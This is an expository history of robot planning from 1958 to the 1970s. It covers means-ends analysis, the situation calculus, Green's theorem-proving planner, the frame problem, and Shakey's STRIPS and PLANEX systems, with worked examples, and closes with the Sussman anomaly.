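# Goal pursuit by planning in autonomous robots

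## The idea of planning in logic, 1958–1969

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A person gives the robot a goal, and the robot uses a description of its own actions to work out which ones should achieve the goal and in what order, then carries them out. Planning ahead distinguishes it from a thermostat, which also steers towards a target but only reacts to the present temperature. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces the field to about 1966 and the need to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. Engineers have since applied planners to spacecraft, freight transport and video games, and in the 2020s they began using language models to write plans for robots. Most of the basic ideas predate these uses and come from a decade of work on problem solving and logic that ended in 1969 with a program that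 could derive a robot's plan as a mathematical proof.

### A robot, a box and a door

Suppose a robot with one gripper is in room A beside a box. Someone wants the box in room B, which is behind a closed door.

A *state* describes the world at one moment. Here a state consists of four facts: which room the robot is in, which room the box is in, whether the door is open, and whether the robot is holding the box. Each has two possible values, which makes sixteen combinations. Four of these are impossible, because the robot cannot hold a box that is in the other room, so twelve states remain. The *goal* is a condition the robot must make true, here that the box is in room B. Six of the twelve states satisfy it.

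The robot also needs an *action model*, a description of when it can do each action (the preconditions) and what the action changes (the effects):

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door | The gripper is empty | The door is open |
| Pick up the box | Robot and box are in the same room; the gripper is empty | The robot is holding the box |
| Carry the box from A to B | The robot is in A and is holding the box; the door is open | Robot and box are in B |

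A *plan* is a set of actions, usually in a fixed order, meant to lead from the present state to the goal. For example, a robot might plan to open a door, pick up a box and carry it through. It has to open the door first because it needs a free gripper to do so.

Aiello and Georgievski express the same idea mathematically, with a finite set *S* of states, a starting state *s*₀, a set of goal states, a set of actions, and a function δ that gives the state δ(*s*, *a*) resulting from action *a* in state *s*. A plan is then a path from *s*₀ to any goal state. This model, which researchers call classical planning, assumes that the starting state is completely known, that each action has exactly one outcome, and that nothing changes unless the robot acts. Even with these simplifications, the number of possible actions grows quickly. With 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 places, Aiello and Georgievski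 count 45 million different ways of loading one container onto one truck. Such a world has too many states to list one by one, so planners describe states by facts and work on the facts.

A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns reaches the goal, provided that the action model is correct. It is *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A program that answered "no plan" to every problem would be sound but useless. A complete planner may run forever on a problem that has no solution if the notation allows infinitely many states.

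The planners of the 1960s expressed facts in *predicate logic*, a formal language for statements about objects. For example, At(box, A) means that the box is in room A. The sign ¬ stands for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then". General statements use ∀*x*, which means "for every *x*", and ∃*x*, which means "there is an *x*", so ∃*x* At(*x*, B) means that something is in room B. This notation is useful because a computer can derive new statements from old ones by fixed rules that never lead from true statements to a false one.

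### Means-ends analysis

A robot with dozens of possible actions cannot try them all in every order. The General Problem Solver (GPS) offered a way to pick out the promising ones. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon presented the program in Paris in June 1959, and Computers and Automation published their paper that July. They had built GPS to imitate college students who solved logic exercises while thinking aloud.

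GPS works on *objects* and on *operators* that turn one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. Its main technique, *means-ends analysis*, finds a difference between the current situation and the goal, then looks for an operator that reduces differences of that kind. Newell, Shaw and Simon illustrated it with a parent who has to get a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, and a car changes distance. But the car does not start because it needs a new battery, and a repair shop has batteries. The parent has to tell the shop about the problem, and so looks for a telephone.

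GPS organises this chain with three types of goal: transform object *a* into object *b*, reduce a difference *d* between them, and apply operator *q* to *a*. To transform *a* into *b*, GPS finds the most important difference between them and sets the goal of reducing it. To reduce the difference, it finds a relevant operator and sets the goal of applying it. If the operator cannot be applied to *a* in its current form, GPS sets a new goal of transforming *a* into an object the operator can be applied to, and repeats the process for that goal.

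In the box example, the difference between the starting state and the goal is the room the box is in. Carrying the box would remove this difference, but the door is closed and the gripper is empty. GPS treats each of these obstacles as a further difference, and the action table has an entry for removing each. GPS tackles the harder differences first, following a ranking that its users supply. If they rank the door above the gripper, the plan is correct. If they rank the gripper above the door, the robot ends up in front of the closed door with its gripper full, and the table contains no action for putting the box down. Means-ends analysis is a *heuristic*, an aid to discovery, and Newell, Shaw and Simon acknowledged in Computers and Automation that heuristics seldom guarantee success.

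The program was "general" because its problem-solving method was separate from the subject matter. It could apply the same method to symbolic logic and trigonometry once someone had described the objects, operators and differences of each. A robot builder could likewise hope to describe the robot's actions once and leave a general program to choose among them.

### Facts that carry their situation

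John McCarthy wanted a general problem-solving program to reason logically. In 1958 he proposed the Advice Taker, which was to solve problems by deducing sentences from other sentences and to act whenever it deduced an instruction. His example was a person sitting at a desk at home who wants to be at the airport. The program was to deduce the first step, walking from the desk to the car, from premises about what one can reach on foot and what one can reach by car.

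Ordinary logic, however, has no way to represent change. At(box, A) is true before the robot carries the box out of room A and false afterwards, but a set of statements containing both At(box, A) and its denial is a contradiction, from which anything follows. *Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws* (McCarthy, 1963) set out a formal theory of situations and of the possibility and effects of actions, intended for the Advice Taker. The *situation calculus*, which grew from this work, labels every changeable fact with the situation in which it holds. At(box, A, *s*₀) means that the box is in room A in situation *s*₀, and it stays true after the box is moved, just as "it rained on Tuesday" stays true on Wednesday.

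An action then becomes a function from situations to situations. If *s* is a situation, carry(*s*) names the situation that results from carrying the box from A to B in *s*. The last row of the action table turns into an axiom, a statement that the reasoner may take as given:

∀*s* [ At(robot, A, *s*) ∧ Holding(box, *s*) ∧ Open(door, *s*) → At(box, B, carry(*s*)) ]

In this notation, the expression carry(pickup(open(*s*₀))) names a situation and, when read from the inside out, also gives the plan for reaching it: open the door, pick up the box, carry it through.

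### Green's planner

Cordell Green, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), turned the idea of planning in logic into a working method. His *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (1969) shows how to replace the question "is there a sequence of actions that gets the object to point *c*?" with "does there exist a situation in which the object is at *c*?" A computer can then try to prove that such a situation exists. If the proof constructs the situation, it also provides the plan.

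Green's program, QA3, proved theorems by *resolution*. It added the denial of the theorem to the axioms, then combined statements in pairs, cancelling a claim in one against its denial in the other, until it reached a contradiction. Green attached a placeholder, the "answer literal", to the denial, and the program filled in the placeholder whenever a step of the proof determined something about the unknown situation.

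His first example has three axioms: an object is at *b* in situation *s*₁, a push can take it from *b* to *c*, and a push can take it from *c* to *d*. The theorem is ∃*s* At(object, *d*, *s*). In outline the proof runs as follows, with push(*b*, *c*, *s*) short for the situation after pushing the object from *b* to *c* in *s*:

| Step | What is left to refute | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| Deny the theorem | ¬At(object, *d*, *s*) | *s* |
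| Combine with the axiom for pushing from *c* to *d* | ¬At(object, *c*, *s*) | push(*c*, *d*, *s*) |
| Combine with the axiom for pushing from *b* to *c* | ¬At(object, *b*, *s*) | push(*c*, *d*, push(*b*, *c*, *s*)) |
| Combine with the starting fact | Nothing: contradiction | push(*c*, *d*, push(*b*, *c*, *s*₁)) |

The last entry is the plan, which is to push the object from *b* to *c* and then from *c* to *d*. In this proof the program found the final action first and worked back to the start, much as GPS does. With other proof strategies, it finds the actions in a different order. Green had shown in earlier work that the answers are correct whichever strategy the program uses, so his planner is sound.

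The method could also handle a little uncertainty. Green described a machine that has to get from *a* to *d*, where action *i* leads from *a* to either *b* or *c*, and nobody can tell in advance which. The machine then needs action *j* if it is at *b* or action *k* if it is at *c*. The plain axioms yield only the answer "*i* then *j*, or *i* then *k*", which is true but doesn't tell the machine which action to take after *i*. With extra axioms for testing a condition, the answer becomes the usable plan "*i*, then *j* if at *b*, otherwise *k*". Green treated missing information in a similar way. If the robot has no route beyond *b* but someone at *b* can supply one, asking for the route becomes a step in the plan.

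SRI had a real robot to plan for, a wheeled cart with a television camera, a range-finder and bumpers but no arm. Green was careful to describe this part of the paper as work in progress. His axiom for the robot's movement is that if the robot is at one place and a path leads to another, the robot will be at the other place after moving along the path. Two colleagues at SRI restated his scheme more simply the next year. In the version of Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, the axiom reads:

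∀*x*, *y*, *s* [ ATR(*x*, *s*) → ATR(*y*, goto(*x*, *y*, *s*)) ]

ATR(*x*, *s*) means that the robot is at place *x* in situation *s*, and goto(*x*, *y*, *s*) is the situation after it has gone from *x* to *y*. That looks like all there is to tell about going somewhere. It is not enough for a planner, which also needs this:

∀*o*, *p*, *x*, *y*, *s* [ OBJECT(*o*, *s*) ∧ AT(*o*, *p*, *s*) → AT(*o*, *p*, goto(*x*, *y*, *s*)) ]

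In words, any object *o* that is at place *p* before the robot goes from *x* to *y* is still at *p* afterwards.

### The frame problem

The second axiom is too obvious for a person to mention, but the prover needs it because the situation calculus treats the situation after an action as new, and the prover has only the facts it can derive about it. Without an axiom stating that the action leaves the box where it was, the prover cannot derive the box's position in the new situation.

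Even in a world of two rooms, the proof of the box-and-door plan needs five inferences about what stays the same, in addition to the effects of three actions. Opening the door leaves the robot in A, the box in A and the gripper empty, all of which the robot needs for picking up the box. Picking up the box leaves the robot in A and the door open, and carrying the box depends on both.

The *frame problem* is the difficulty of stating in logic everything that an action leaves unchanged. With 10 actions and 100 facts, there are 1,000 action-fact pairs. If each action changes three facts, 30 pairs need an axiom stating that the fact changes, and 970 need one stating that it doesn't. Variables reduce the number of axioms somewhat. Green used a single axiom to state that a push leaves every object except the pushed one in place. But that axiom covers only one action and one kind of fact, so others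 are needed to state that doors stay open and lamps stay lit while the robot pushes.

People write the axioms only once, but the planner spends time applying them in every search. If the first action of a twenty-step plan opens a door and the last depends on its being open, the prover must show that the door stays open through the eighteen actions in between. Green himself noted that when a solution depends on many changeable conditions, the prover must establish each of them again in each situation it considers, which takes a long time. Raphael (1970), in *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, listed this as one of the major disadvantages of the approach. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, recall that Green's work drew their attention to the problem. They avoided it in their own planner by assuming that an action changes only what its description lists, and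 Raymond Reiter later found a compact solution that stays within logic.

### One search for two jobs

Green's planner was slow partly because it needed so many axioms, but also because it combined two kinds of search. One goes from state to state and looks for the action to try next. The other stays inside a single state and works out what follows from the facts there, for instance whether the door is open or whether the goal already holds. Green's program gave both to the same prover as one large theorem. A resolution prover chooses which statements to combine largely by their form, and an inference that takes the robot into a new situation has much the same form as one that checks a detail of the old one. The program might therefore start proving that the gripper is empty and, before finishing, turn to the consequences of a third and fourth action. Nilsson and Fikes called the result "gross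 inefficiency", and added that the combined search makes it harder to apply any knowledge of what the statements are about. For example, there is no good way to tell the program that doors matter more than lamps.

The method's success depended heavily on how people formulated the problem. Several users of QA3 tried it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of discs from peg to peg without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Many of their sets of axioms produced no solution, but one set of 13 axioms did very well on the three-disc puzzle. With it, the program generated 98 statements, kept 25 and used 13 of those in its proof of a seven-move solution. This set described the contents of all three pegs in a single fact, so each move replaced the whole description and the prover had no separate facts to carry forward. A robot's surroundings do not fit into one such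 fact. Even for the puzzle, Green warned that a fourth disc could make the search much harder.

Almost thirty years later, in *Event Calculus Planning Revisited*, Shanahan (1997) singled out the "negligible gap" between the logical specification and the program that runs as the method's most pleasing feature. The planner uses the same axioms that define the problem, so there is no separate layer of code where an error about the world could go unnoticed. Shanahan tried to recover this feature with a different logic and style of proof.

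### When a plan deserves trust

Anyone who sends the robot to move the box relies on four conditions, any one of which can fail while the others hold: the planner is sound, the action model is true, sensing and execution work as the plan assumes, and the goal captures what the person wants.

An unsound planner might return "pick up the box, open the door, carry the box through" for a robot that needs an empty gripper to open the door. This plan fails at its second step even if the action model is accurate, the motors work and the goal is right. Green's proof of correctness rules out only this kind of failure, because any errors in the axioms carry over into the proof.

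Suppose the door has a spring and swings shut as soon as the robot lets go. The plan follows logically from an action model in which open doors stay open, but the robot walks into the door with the box in its gripper. Axioms about what stays the same are especially prone to this error because they rule out every interaction their writer did not think of. Green pointed out that one of his own axioms, that only the pushed object moves, is false whenever that object bumps into another.

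The robot can also have a true description of its actions and still fail when it acts. Its camera may register a closed door as open, or the box may slip from its gripper in the doorway. SRI's cart, which could move things only by pushing them with its bumper, constantly had such trouble. Objects slid off line, the floor was uneven, the planner had no information about how the weight was distributed, and the only feedback during a push was whether the bumper still touched anything. Green proposed a loop in which the robot pushes, backs up, looks where the object is, and plans again from there. "Hopefully, the process converges", he wrote. Fikes and Nilsson report that when the finished robot carried out its plans, the state it reached often differed from the planned one because of faults in its model of the world, its moving parts, or both.

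The goal may leave out something that the person cares about. "The box is in room B" is true in six of the twelve states. In three of those the door is open, which is a problem if room B is a cold store. The goal is also met if the robot carries the box upside down and spills its contents, since the planner's states contain no fact about which way up the box is. When McCarthy presented the Advice Taker in 1958, a critic in the discussion made a related complaint. He asked how wanting to be at the airport could imply walking to the car, when calling a taxi might be cheaper and one could also decide to cancel the flight.

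## STRIPS and the robot Shakey, 1969–1972

The cart Green had planned for shook so much when it moved that its builders at SRI called it Shakey. They worked on it from 1966 to 1972 and completed two versions. The second, finished in 1971, had almost the same vehicle but largely new software, including two programs that each addressed a different weakness in Green's approach. STRIPS, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, planned without axioms stating what each action leaves unchanged. PLANEX supervised the robot while it carried out the plan, and could repeat a step, skip one or call for a new plan.

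### The robot and its layers of control

Shakey was about the size of a small refrigerator. It carried a rack of electronics on a platform with two motor-driven wheels. Its head, which could turn and tilt, held a television camera and a range-finder. Touch sensors known as cat-whiskers stopped the robot when it bumped into something, and a push bar let it move boxes. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of the project's technical reports, says that a radio link connected the robot to a large computer, a PDP-10 with 192K words of memory. According to The Robot Report, Shakey's programs took up over 300,000 words by the time SRI filmed the robot, so they could not all have been in memory at once.

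The researchers kept Shakey's surroundings simple enough for its camera. There were seven rooms, eight doors and several boxes about two feet high with plain painted faces, and dark baseboards marked where the walls met the floor. The researchers gave Shakey no arm because they wanted to study the programs that direct a robot and expected even a very simple vehicle to raise hard problems.

All the programs shared a *world model*, a list of facts in predicate logic about the rooms, doors, boxes and robot. For the task SRI later filmed, the list started with 170 entries, including the robot's estimated position and the probable error in that estimate. The program raised the error estimate after every movement. When the error estimate passed a set limit, the robot photographed a nearby doorway or corner whose position was in the model and used the picture to correct its estimated position.

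Nilsson's collection divides the system into five levels:

| Level | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| PLANEX | Chooses the step to carry out next | Repeat a failed push |
| STRIPS | Finds a plan | Go to a door, go through it, push a box |
| Intermediate-level actions | Carry out one step of a plan | Go through a door; block a door with a box |
| Low-level actions | Operate one motor or sensor | Roll forward; tilt the camera; take a picture |
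| Vehicle | Moves and senses | Motors, camera, touch sensors, radio link |

The intermediate-level actions could already cope with small mishaps. Each was a table of conditions and responses. The program found the first true condition in the table, carried out the response, and started again. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) reproduces the table for going through a door. If the robot is in front of an open door, it drives through. If it is near an open door but not in front, it lines itself up. If it is near a door that may or may not be open, it takes a picture. If the door is closed, the attempt ends. Otherwise, the robot drives to a point near the door. To avoid endless repetition, the program normally tried a row at most three times before returning control to the level above.

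### Operators that list only changes

STRIPS knew each intermediate-level action through an *operator*, which gives the preconditions as a formula and splits the effects into two lists. The delete list contains facts that may stop being true, and the add list contains facts that become true. This is Shakey's operator for blocking a door, with the parameters spelled out as words:

| Part | BLOCK(*door*, *room*, *box*) |
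|---|---|
| Preconditions | INROOM(robot, *room*) ∧ INROOM(*box*, *room*) ∧ PUSHABLE(*box*) ∧ UNBLOCKED(*door*, *room*) ∧ ∃*y* JOINSROOMS(*door*, *room*, *y*) |
| Delete list | AT(robot, any, any); AT(*box*, any, any); UNBLOCKED(*door*, *room*); NEXTTO(robot, any); NEXTTO(*box*, any); NEXTTO(any, *box*) |
| Add list | BLOCKED(*door*, *room*, *box*); NEXTTO(robot, *box*) |

The robot and a pushable box must be in the same room, and the door must be free and belong to that room. "Any" matches every value, so AT(robot, any, any) removes the robot's old coordinates.

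To work out the state after an action, STRIPS copies the model, deletes the facts on the delete list and adds those on the add list. All other facts carry over, which Fikes and Nilsson later called the "STRIPS assumption". When the robot blocks a door, the planner therefore does no work to keep the facts about the other rooms, doors and boxes, whereas Green's prover had to re-derive each one it needed.

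The assumption requires whoever writes the lists to be more careful, because an omission leaves a false fact in the model. Nilsson and Fikes dealt with one source of such errors, the conclusions that the program draws from other facts. Suppose the program works out from the coordinates of two boxes that they are next to each other, and stores that conclusion. When the robot pushes one of them away, the program deletes the old coordinates but might keep the conclusion. They therefore had the program record which basic facts each conclusion depends on, and treat the conclusion as invalid once any of those facts is deleted.

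BLOCK's delete list can leave an outdated fact in the model. If the box is already in front of another door of the same room, pushing it away frees that door, but nothing on the delete list removes the older BLOCKED fact. Unless the program had recorded that this fact depended on the box's position, the model would now have one box blocking two doors.

### How a failed proof points to an action

STRIPS still used Green's theorem prover, QA3, but only to answer questions about a single state, such as whether the goal holds in it or whether the robot can do a certain action there. It used means-ends analysis to search from state to state. This separated the search for proofs from the search through states, which Green's planner had combined.

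Users of GPS had to define the possible differences between a state and a goal themselves. STRIPS derived these differences from its theorem prover's failed attempts to prove the goal. An unfinished proof contains statements that the prover could not cancel, and an action is relevant if a fact on its add list would cancel one of them.

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, work through a small case. The robot is in room R1, BOX1 is in room R2, and door D1 joins the two. The goal is to have some box in R1:

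∃*x* [ BOX(*x*) ∧ INROOM(*x*, R1) ]

The prover starts by assuming the goal is false, meaning that every *x* is either not a box or not in R1. The fact BOX(BOX1) rules out the first alternative for BOX1, leaving ¬INROOM(BOX1, R1). Nothing in the model contradicts this, so the proof stops.

STRIPS now searches the add lists. Pushing a box through a door puts the box in the next room, so the add list of that operator, PUSHTHRU, can supply INROOM(BOX1, R1). The operator's preconditions become the next goal. The robot and BOX1 must be in the same room, and a door must lead from there to R1. The prover finds BOX1 in R2 and the door D1, but cannot prove INROOM(robot, R2). GOTHRU, the operator for going through a door, can supply this fact, and its preconditions already hold. STRIPS applies GOTHRU to the model, finds that the robot can now push the box, applies PUSHTHRU, and proves the goal in the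 resulting state. The plan is for the robot to go through D1 into R2 and push BOX1 back through D1 into R1.

Usually several actions are relevant, so STRIPS builds a tree of alternatives. It chooses which branch to pursue using heuristics such as the number of goals still open and the complexity of the unfinished proof. The choice of actions is also heuristic. Fikes and Nilsson point out that the relevance test ignores delete lists, so an action may supply the missing fact but also remove one that the proof had already used.

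In 1971 Nilsson and Fikes reported three trials of STRIPS in a world of five rooms, counting the corridor. STRIPS took 66 seconds to plan how to push three boxes together, a version of the problem that Green's planner had failed to solve. It took 123 seconds to plan a route to a place in another room, and the theorem prover used 105 of them. The third task was to turn on a light whose switch was too high for the robot to reach. In 113 seconds STRIPS found a six-step plan: go to a box, climb on it, climb off it, push it to the switch, climb on it again, and turn on the light. The first climb is pointless, but a sound planner may return such a plan because soundness requires only that the plan reach the goal. The real Shakey could not climb boxes or work switches.

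### Blocking a door

The best-known demonstration began with a sentence typed in English: use BOX2 to block door DPDPCLK from room RCLK. A translation program turned it into the goal formula

BLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2)

Shakey started in a room called RUNI, whose only door led to RMYS, the "mystery room", whose contents were missing from the world model. RMYS also had doors to RCLK, a room with a clock on the wall; RPDP, the PDP-10 computer room; and a room with a ramp. Each door was named after the two rooms it joined. BOX2 was in RCLK with two other boxes.

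A five-step plan achieves the goal: go to the door between RUNI and RMYS, go through it, go to the door between RMYS and the clock room, go through that, and block DPDPCLK with BOX2. STRIPS did not hand over the plan in this form. It replaced the names of particular rooms, doors and boxes by parameters, and then filled in only those that the goal fixed. The others stayed open until the robot acted:

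| Step | Plan with open parameters | First filling | Second filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to door *p* | DUNIMYS | DMYSPDP |
| 2 | Go through *p* from room *q* to room *r* | RUNI to RMYS | RMYS to RPDP |
| 3 | Go to door *s* | DMYSCLK | DPDPCLK |
| 4 | Go through *s* from *r* to RCLK | RMYS to RCLK | RPDP to RCLK |
| 5 | Block DPDPCLK in RCLK with BOX2 | No change | No change |

Shakey reached the mystery room by the first filling. The experimenters then put a box in front of DMYSCLK, the door it was about to use. Shakey had no facts about what was in this room, so it took a picture to check its path before moving on. The picture showed an obstacle. A vision program measured the object, named it BOX3, added it to the model and recorded that it was blocking the door. The program also recorded BOX3 as pushable, although nobody had tested this.

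Step 3 was now impossible with its current values. PLANEX searched for other values of the open parameters that would make the plan work from where the robot stood, and found the second set. Shakey went through the computer room instead, entered the clock room by the door it had to block, and pushed BOX2 around another box and against that door. Nilsson reprints this account from a report that SRI wrote before the experiment. The team later ran and filmed the experiment, and Fikes and colleagues confirm the central episode, in which the robot finds a box in front of the door to the third room and reaches that room through a fourth one.

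STRIPS did not have to search again because the detour, like the original route, went through two doors with one room between them. A detour through three doors would have required a new plan.

The goal formula mentions one door and one box, and nothing led the planner to consider anything else. After the task, BOX3 blocked one entrance to the clock room and BOX2 blocked another. The door to the ramp room was the only remaining way to the rest of the building. If something had also blocked that door from the far side, Shakey would have achieved its goal but trapped itself, and could have got out only by undoing what it had just done.

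### How PLANEX chose the next step

Shakey rarely ended a step in exactly the state the planner had predicted, but Fikes and Nilsson note that most mismatches did not matter. If the robot ends up facing north instead of east, for example, it can still push the box. PLANEX therefore had to identify which facts the rest of the plan depended on.

Fikes (1971) called the set of these facts a *kernel* in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*. A plan of *n* steps has *n* + 1 kernels, and PLANEX computes them backwards from the goal. The last, *K*ₙ₊₁, contains the facts that STRIPS used to prove the goal. For each earlier step *i*, the kernel *K*ᵢ contains the facts that STRIPS used to prove the preconditions of step *i*, plus every fact in *K*ᵢ₊₁ that step *i* does not add.

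Since neighbouring kernels share many facts, the SRI group stored them all in one *triangle table*. For the plan that fetches BOX1 from R2, it looks like this:

| Needed for | From the starting state | Added by step 1 | Added by step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: go through D1 into R2 | Robot in R1; D1 joins R1 and R2 | | |
| Step 2: push BOX1 through D1 into R1 | BOX1 in R2; D1 joins R1 and R2 | Robot in R2 | |
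| Goal: a box in R1 | BOX1 is a box | Nothing | BOX1 in R1 |

The kernel for a step is the rectangle formed by that step's row and all the rows below it, limited to the columns for the initial facts and the facts added by earlier steps. The kernel for step 1 is the whole first column of facts. The kernel for step 2 is the two lower rows without the last column, which contain the facts that BOX1 is a box and is in R2, that D1 joins the rooms, and that the robot is in R2. The goal's kernel is the bottom row.

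After each action, PLANEX checks the kernels backward from the goal's and runs the step for the first one that is true. Suppose BOX1 slips off the push bar and stays in R2 with the robot. The goal's kernel is false and the kernel for step 2 is true, so the robot pushes again. If a person carries BOX1 into R1 while the robot is on its way, the goal's kernel becomes true and the robot stops. If the person instead takes the box to a third room that has no door to R1, no kernel is true, and PLANEX calls STRIPS for a new plan.

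Fikes traced all three responses in a longer example, which he described as an anticipated run. The robot is to gather three boxes, but its model contains three errors. The model shows the first box in the wrong place, when it is already beside the second, omits another box, and shows a closed door as open. The robot sets off for the first box and bumps into the unknown one. It adds this box to the model, and PLANEX repeats the step with a different route. When the robot arrives and touches nothing, it takes a picture and corrects the first box's position. The model now shows the first two boxes side by side, so PLANEX skips the step that pushes them together. At the closed door, no kernel is true. STRIPS then receives each kernel of the old plan as a possible goal, so it only has to find a way back onto that plan. It finds a five-step detour through another room, and the last step of the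 old plan then completes the task.

The rule also lets the robot skip some unnecessary steps in a plan. In the plan for the light switch, the robot climbs on the box and off again before pushing it, though everything the later steps need is already true before the climb. A robot able to climb would go to the box, PLANEX would find the kernel for pushing it already true, and the robot would skip the climb. Fikes and colleagues mention this as a by-product of checking kernels from the end.

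Shakey's designers had considered making a new plan after every step, which would remove many of these difficulties, but rejected it because it would take too much computation. However, if the robot ends up somewhere unexpected, a new plan from there may be shorter than the rest of the old one, and PLANEX does not check for one as long as some kernel is true.

Kernels also extend the planner's soundness from the start of a plan to every point along it. In Fikes's formulation, if the kernel for a step is true in the robot's surroundings, and if actions have the effects in their descriptions, then the robot can carry out the remaining steps and they will complete the task. Both conditions concern the real world, however, and PLANEX could check a kernel only against the world model.

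### Plans kept for later use

STRIPS stored its plans with parameters as MACROPs, or macro operators, which it could use as single actions in later plans. The difficulty was determining which names a plan depended on. If the robot can push boxes only from R2 to R1, for example, the plan has to keep the name R2. But replacing every occurrence of a name with the same parameter would be needlessly strict. The box-fetching plan would then always return the box to the room where the robot started, although the same two steps can also push it into a third room.

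Fikes and colleagues solved this with a program that first gives every occurrence of a name its own parameter. The program then repeats the proof of each step's preconditions in the same order as before, and makes two parameters equal only where the proof requires it. For the box-fetching plan, the proofs require the robot's first destination to be the room with the box, but they don't specify the final room.

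An early version of the method contained a fault. Take a plan that pushes one box to one place and a second box to another. In the original plan the second push leaves the first box where it is, and the program assumed that this would hold for the general plan too. But nothing prevented STRIPS from filling in the same box twice, with two different places. It then had a plan whose listed result was one box in two places at once, which Fikes and colleagues called an "embarrassment". Their repair attaches a condition to the result:

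*box*₁ ≠ *box*₂ → AT(*box*₁, *place*₁)

The first box is still at the first place only if the two boxes are different. The description of a single push was correct, but the way the program combined two of these descriptions was unsound.

When STRIPS looks for a relevant action, it can take the opening steps of a stored plan up to any point, and leave out those that do not contribute to what it needs. In one illustration a stored plan of seven steps shrinks to three. Fikes and colleagues tested the effect with a series of five problems, which they ran with and without stored plans. Times are in minutes and seconds:

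| Problem | Without stored plans | With stored plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Push two boxes together, then go to the next room | 3:05 (4 steps) | 3:05 (4 steps) |
| 2. The same with other boxes and rooms, starting one room away | 9:42 (6 steps) | 3:54 (6 steps) |
| 3. Go through a second room and a closed door into a third | 7:03 (5 steps) | 6:34 (5 steps) |
| 4. Go to the next room and push three boxes together | 14:09 (7 steps) | 4:37 (6 steps) |
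| 5. Cross to a fourth room, opening a door on the way, and push two pairs of boxes together | Not solved | 9:13 (11 steps) |

Stored plans did not help with the first problem because there were none yet. They cut the time for the fourth to a third and made the fifth solvable. For the fifth, STRIPS joined the entire plan from problem 3 to the entire plan from problem 4. The plan from problem 4 was for pushing three boxes together, and STRIPS could reuse it because its general form allows the second push to involve a different pair of boxes. The times include generalizing each new plan, because PLANEX needed the general form to supervise the robot. In problem 5 this took 3 minutes and 24 seconds, more than a third of the total.

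These figures come from favourable conditions. The researchers designed the problems to show the different uses of stored plans, and they kept the search small by closing, in the model, the doors to all rooms that a problem did not involve. Problems 3 and 5 required opening a door, which Shakey could not do, so the results concern only planning, and no robot carried out the whole series. In a second series of eight problems, the system built up to a 19-step plan for fetching three boxes from three rooms and pushing them together. STRIPS deleted any stored plan that a longer one contained, but Fikes and colleagues expected a growing collection to overwhelm the planner eventually. They suggested discarding rarely used plans but had not tried it.

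### What the system took for granted

Looking back in 1993, Fikes and Nilsson described STRIPS as "extremely limited". It assumed that only one action could happen at a time, that actions took no time, and that nothing changed unless the robot changed it. The experimenter who put BOX3 in front of a door violated the last assumption. PLANEX could deal with such a change once the robot had noticed it, but STRIPS could not plan for one in advance, for example by preferring a route with an alternative in case a door closed.

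They also judged their answer to the frame problem "vague and flawed". The add and delete lists work well for simple facts such as a box's position. But a world model could contain any statement in predicate logic, and there was no precise account of which statements could safely stay in the model after an action until Vladimir Lifschitz supplied one.

Their third criticism is that PLANEX accepted whatever the sensors had put into the model. It would have treated an imaginary box in a doorway exactly as it treated BOX3. If a fact in a kernel was false, PLANEX made no allowance for camera error, and if a fact was uncertain, it did not send the robot to look again. The levels below did somewhat better, since they kept track of the robot's position error and took pictures to reduce it, but they could also introduce mistakes. According to one of the reports in Nilsson, the program that checked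 pictures for a clear path mistook the texture of the floor tiles for an obstacle at steep camera angles. The researchers saw a way to fix that, but expected shadows and reflections to keep causing false alarms.

The system also could not correct its descriptions of actions. Fikes and colleagues noted that if an action repeatedly failed to produce one of the effects on its add list, PLANEX would keep choosing it, because it relied on the description being true. They named three remedies: remove the effect from the list, restrict the preconditions to cases where the action works, or improve the program that carries it out. They offered no method for doing any of these automatically, and remarked that the problem arises only with real robots, since a simulated action does whatever its description specifies. Nilsson later extended the idea of the monitor in "teleo-reactive" programs, which build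 the checks into the plan itself.

Shakey was the first robot to receive a Milestone award from the engineers' association IEEE (Robohub, *Shakey is first robot to receive IEEE Milestone award*, 2017). It is famous much more for combining perception, planning and action in one machine than for how long it ran. Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, writes that it could form and carry out a block-pushing plan over a period of hours "on a very good day". Edward Feigenbaum, a contributor to Kuipers and colleagues, guesses that it probably never covered one kilometre in its whole life. He compares this with the 1,000 kilometres that three robots at Carnegie Mellon University had together driven through the university's buildings by November 2014. Over such a short distance, PLANEX can have encountered only a few of the ways a plan can go wrong.

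## Goals that interfere, and what was proved about planners, 1973–2006

Shakey's best-known task had a single goal, getting a box in front of a door. Most tasks have several goals, and the steps that achieve one can undo another. In 1973 HACKER, a planner that Gerald Jay Sussman wrote at MIT, had this problem with three toy blocks and could overcome it only with what Sussman called a "hack". *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (Chapman, 1985) recounts how the search for a cleaner solution drove planning research for the next four years. Researchers then studied what planners can and cannot guarantee, and by 2006 some planners were fast enough for large problems.

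### Three blocks

Block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The robot can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The puzzle became known as the *Sussman anomaly*, although Chapman credits it to Allen Brown.

Suppose a planner starts with the goal of A on B. The robot moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again before it can put B on C. Starting with B on C is worse. The robot can do that at once, but C is still on A, so it must then take the tower apart to reach A.

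A program that keeps restoring whichever goal has become false eventually achieves both. It needs five moves if it first works on getting A onto B, and seven if it first works on getting B onto C. The shortest plan has three moves: put C on the table, put B on C, and put A on B. In this plan, the robot starts working towards A on B, interrupts that work to put B on C, and then finishes. A planner cannot find this plan if it adds only the steps its current goal needs and completes that goal before turning to the next.

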